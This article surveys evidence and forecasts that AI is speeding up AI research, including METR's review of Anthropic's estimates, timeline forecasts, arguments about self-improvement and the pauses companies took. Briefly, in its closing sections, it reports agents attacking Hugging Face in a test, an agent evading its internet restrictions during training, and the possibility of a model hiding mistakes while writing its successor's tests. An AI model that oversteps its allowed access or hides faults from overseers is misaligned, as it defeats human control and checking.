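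Anthropic's public estimates had been lower. In its public August risk report, the company judged that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below a twofold speed-up, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

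The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and automation of research is plausibly the cause. Because expected progress counts, Anthropic could tell investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, one day after a document on Claude Mythos 5.2 said that this model had not. Zinner notes that Anthropic called its assessment of the model "uncertain". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

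### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers far more than twofold:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing. If computing grows no faster than before, software has to make up the whole difference. Suppose each normally contributes half of progress. Doubling the total then takes three times as much progress in software, and if software normally contributes two thirds, it takes 2.5 times as much.
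2. Better software takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in software. Cotra allows for a gain of two to three times, which requires four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace, labour must therefore become still more productive, perhaps by a factor of ten.

She means researchers who work as if they had ten days for every calendar day, which is worth much more than having ten times as many people. Her figure is close to the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's informal staff polls, but the match would be weak support even if the polls were sound, because she derived her figure by assuming that METR was right about the doubling.

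We can also work in reverse from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in March. The square root of four is two, so software would progress twice as fast. If software normally contributes half of progress, total progress would be 1.5 times as fast, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Whether AI has doubled progress or raised it by half therefore depends partly on whether the true labour gain is nearer tenfold or fourfold, which nobody has measured well.

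Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single doubling in speed doesn't establish that the acceleration will compound, because progress could continue at the new speed. Only further increases would show the feedback strengthening. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks during the assessment and isn't confident in this conclusion.

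### Forecasts of different events

Published forecasts range from 2027 to the middle of the century, but they are for different events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives dates for two of these events. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave the group's dates for an "automated coder", defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's later *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher". The table lists both with Clark's prediction, OpenAI's target and a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and people with strong forecasting records.

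| Source | Event | Date | Condition or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 | Forecast from April |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
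| Clark | An AI could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement | At least 60% likely by the end of 2028 | He doesn't expect it in 2026 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company's target |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for the best forecasters | If it happens before 2100 |

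The AI Futures Project's milestones are easier to reach than they sound, because both compare AI alone with people alone, not with people and AI together. Suppose a company's engineers and AI agents together produce ten units of work a month, while the agents alone would produce four and the engineers without AI would produce three. The company would keep the agents if it had to choose, so it has reached the milestone, even though dismissing the engineers would reduce its output by 60%.

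Clark's event is demanding in a different way, because no person may contribute. He expects a demonstration with a small model to come first, since frontier models are far more expensive and take many people's work. His forecast is about what an AI could do, not whether a company would let it. It also doesn't specify a speed, so an AI that took two years and a lot of money to build a slightly better successor would presumably qualify.

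The event forecast in the survey covers law, medicine, finance and every other mainly non-physical occupation, so an AI could build its successor and still trail good professionals in some of these fields. This explains only part of the gap between 2028 and 2050, because anyone who expects automated research to produce superintelligence within months should expect AI to catch up with professionals in the other occupations soon afterwards. The panel's median expert evidently doubts that automated research will come so soon, or that its effects will spread so quickly. The survey took place in April and May, before METR's assessment.

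The AI Futures Project has changed its dates this year. Until the summer it forecast when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons to the level it thought the job required. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that level from three years of human work to one, and his date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon, if any, would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI) minus one, which is zero when AI doesn't help. If that quantity starts at one and doubles every six months, engineers go from two times their speed without AI to nine times in a year and a half.

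The largest revision came in November. Kokotajlo had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, but in their update after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues all expected one in 2027. They calculate that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. Their forecast also depends on an estimate whose supporting evidence they haven't seen.

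AI progress is ahead of the scenario on this measure but slower than predicted on others. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on the scenario's other quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, their preliminary figure was 75%.

### The case for lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that models are improving themselves but expects too much friction for a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects before METR's assessment, he predicts that progress over the next few years will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

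Lambert thinks the research that agents can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on one test, but a model that scores better isn't always more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together in a single model. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in gaining the last few percent of performance, especially without harming other skills. He remembers similar excitement about automatic searches for model designs when he was a doctoral student, but those searches never changed his job.

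Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, gives perhaps the best reply. He compares AI research with mathematics, where models that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 now produce major results. Noahpinion quotes him as crediting the models' persistence, which lets them find many results that people could have reached but hadn't. The comparison is encouraging for work with a clear test of success, but less so for choosing between ten objectives at once, because noisy experiments may mislead and can't be checked line by line as a proof can.

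Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running agents in parallel, because copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas and people have to supervise them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and may manage thirty or forty, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Clark replies in effect that agents can already manage other agents. Better models can also help without more copies, if each agent makes fewer mistakes and finishes a chain of dependent steps sooner. Cotra has this kind of gain in mind when she compares AI to extra time instead of extra staff, though everyone would still have to wait for experiments to run.

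The last friction is competition for resources, because laboratories have to decide which teams get chips and which ideas to back. Lambert doubts that they will hand billions of dollars of computing to AI without people in charge, though he doesn't consider this friction large on its own. Forethought's answer to computing shortages also applies here, since more efficient experiments need fewer chips and therefore fewer decisions by senior managers. Companies also have a commercial reason to remove the friction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as making "closing the loop" its core business plan.

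Lambert and Clark both expect AI to take over most engineering and many routine experiments, but they disagree about whether this is enough to keep progress accelerating without new ideas of the kind that led to reasoning models. METR's result doesn't settle the disagreement, because a lasting doubling of the pace would be compatible with Lambert's more linear path.

### Three futures, according to Anthropic

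In June Anthropic described three ways the trend could develop. Progress could stall while today's AI spreads through the economy, perhaps because good judgement doesn't come from more computing and data, or because chips and electricity run short. AI could automate most of its own development while people still set directions and judge results. Or AI could design and build its successors by itself, at a pace limited by computing power.

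Anthropic thought a stall unlikely, because none of the abilities it measures had yet stopped improving. It said its evidence favoured the middle course, in which people remain in charge of much more productive organisations. It called full self-improvement plausible if current trends continue, but gave no probability. Anthropic has a stake in this judgement, since investors would pay less for a company that expected progress to stall. But its staff told METR that AI was still speeding up research mainly by assisting people, which fits the middle course.

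The last two futures may be hard to tell apart from outside, because people could remain formally in charge while approving nearly everything that agents propose. Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation thezvi quotes, expects that if the trend in Anthropic's automation index continues, Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps come close to full automation by the end of that year.

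### Less time to check

Faster development leaves less time to find faults. Suppose a company needs six weeks to test a new model thoroughly. Testing takes about a quarter of the cycle if models are six months apart, but about half if they are three months apart. The company then has to slow down, run more tests at once, or test less. Code review involves the same choice, which is why Anthropic already relies on Claude to check code its engineers can't read in time.

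Anthropic has told investors that AI could speed up model development so much that the company can't develop and test suitable safety measures fast enough to keep up. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic doesn't currently expect that it could safely let Claude design and create new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. The company is considering changes to its safety policy that would preserve human control.

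Another danger is that a model passes its faults to its successors. Alignment means making an AI behave as its developers intend, and Clark illustrates how small failures could compound. If an alignment method is 99.9% accurate and each generation repeats the error, accuracy falls to 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, after 50 generations and to about 61% after 500. At four generations a year, 50 would take more than 12 years. But if the method were 99% accurate, accuracy would fall to about 61% after only 50 generations.

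The calculation assumes that nobody fixes faults between generations. People and AI systems may catch some, and better models may be better at catching them. Faults could also grow faster than the formula implies if a model that hides its mistakes helps write the tests for the next one. Anthropic says it is uncertain which would happen, and that developers might lack the tools to tell which was happening.

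### Choosing to go slower

OpenAI showed in 2026 that a company can stop parts of this work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and held back its largest planned training run until late August. In September an agent got around its internet restrictions during training, and OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to press reports. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so these decisions delayed its progress but did not end it.

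On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic has committed to only part of this plan on its own. It will give outside evaluators a place inside the company, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down unless others do.

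Anthropic argues that a company that stops alone mainly changes who is in the lead. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification is difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips they use have many other purposes. Each developer would also gain by secretly continuing while the others stopped.

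An agreement would need a measure for deciding when developers should stop and when they can resume. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has proposed tracking the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. It would be harder to dispute than staff surveys, but it wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from AI. Anthropic's threshold does depend on the cause of improvement, which made it hard to apply. Anthropic concluded that its summer models had not crossed the threshold, while METR, using much of the same internal data, thought they might have.
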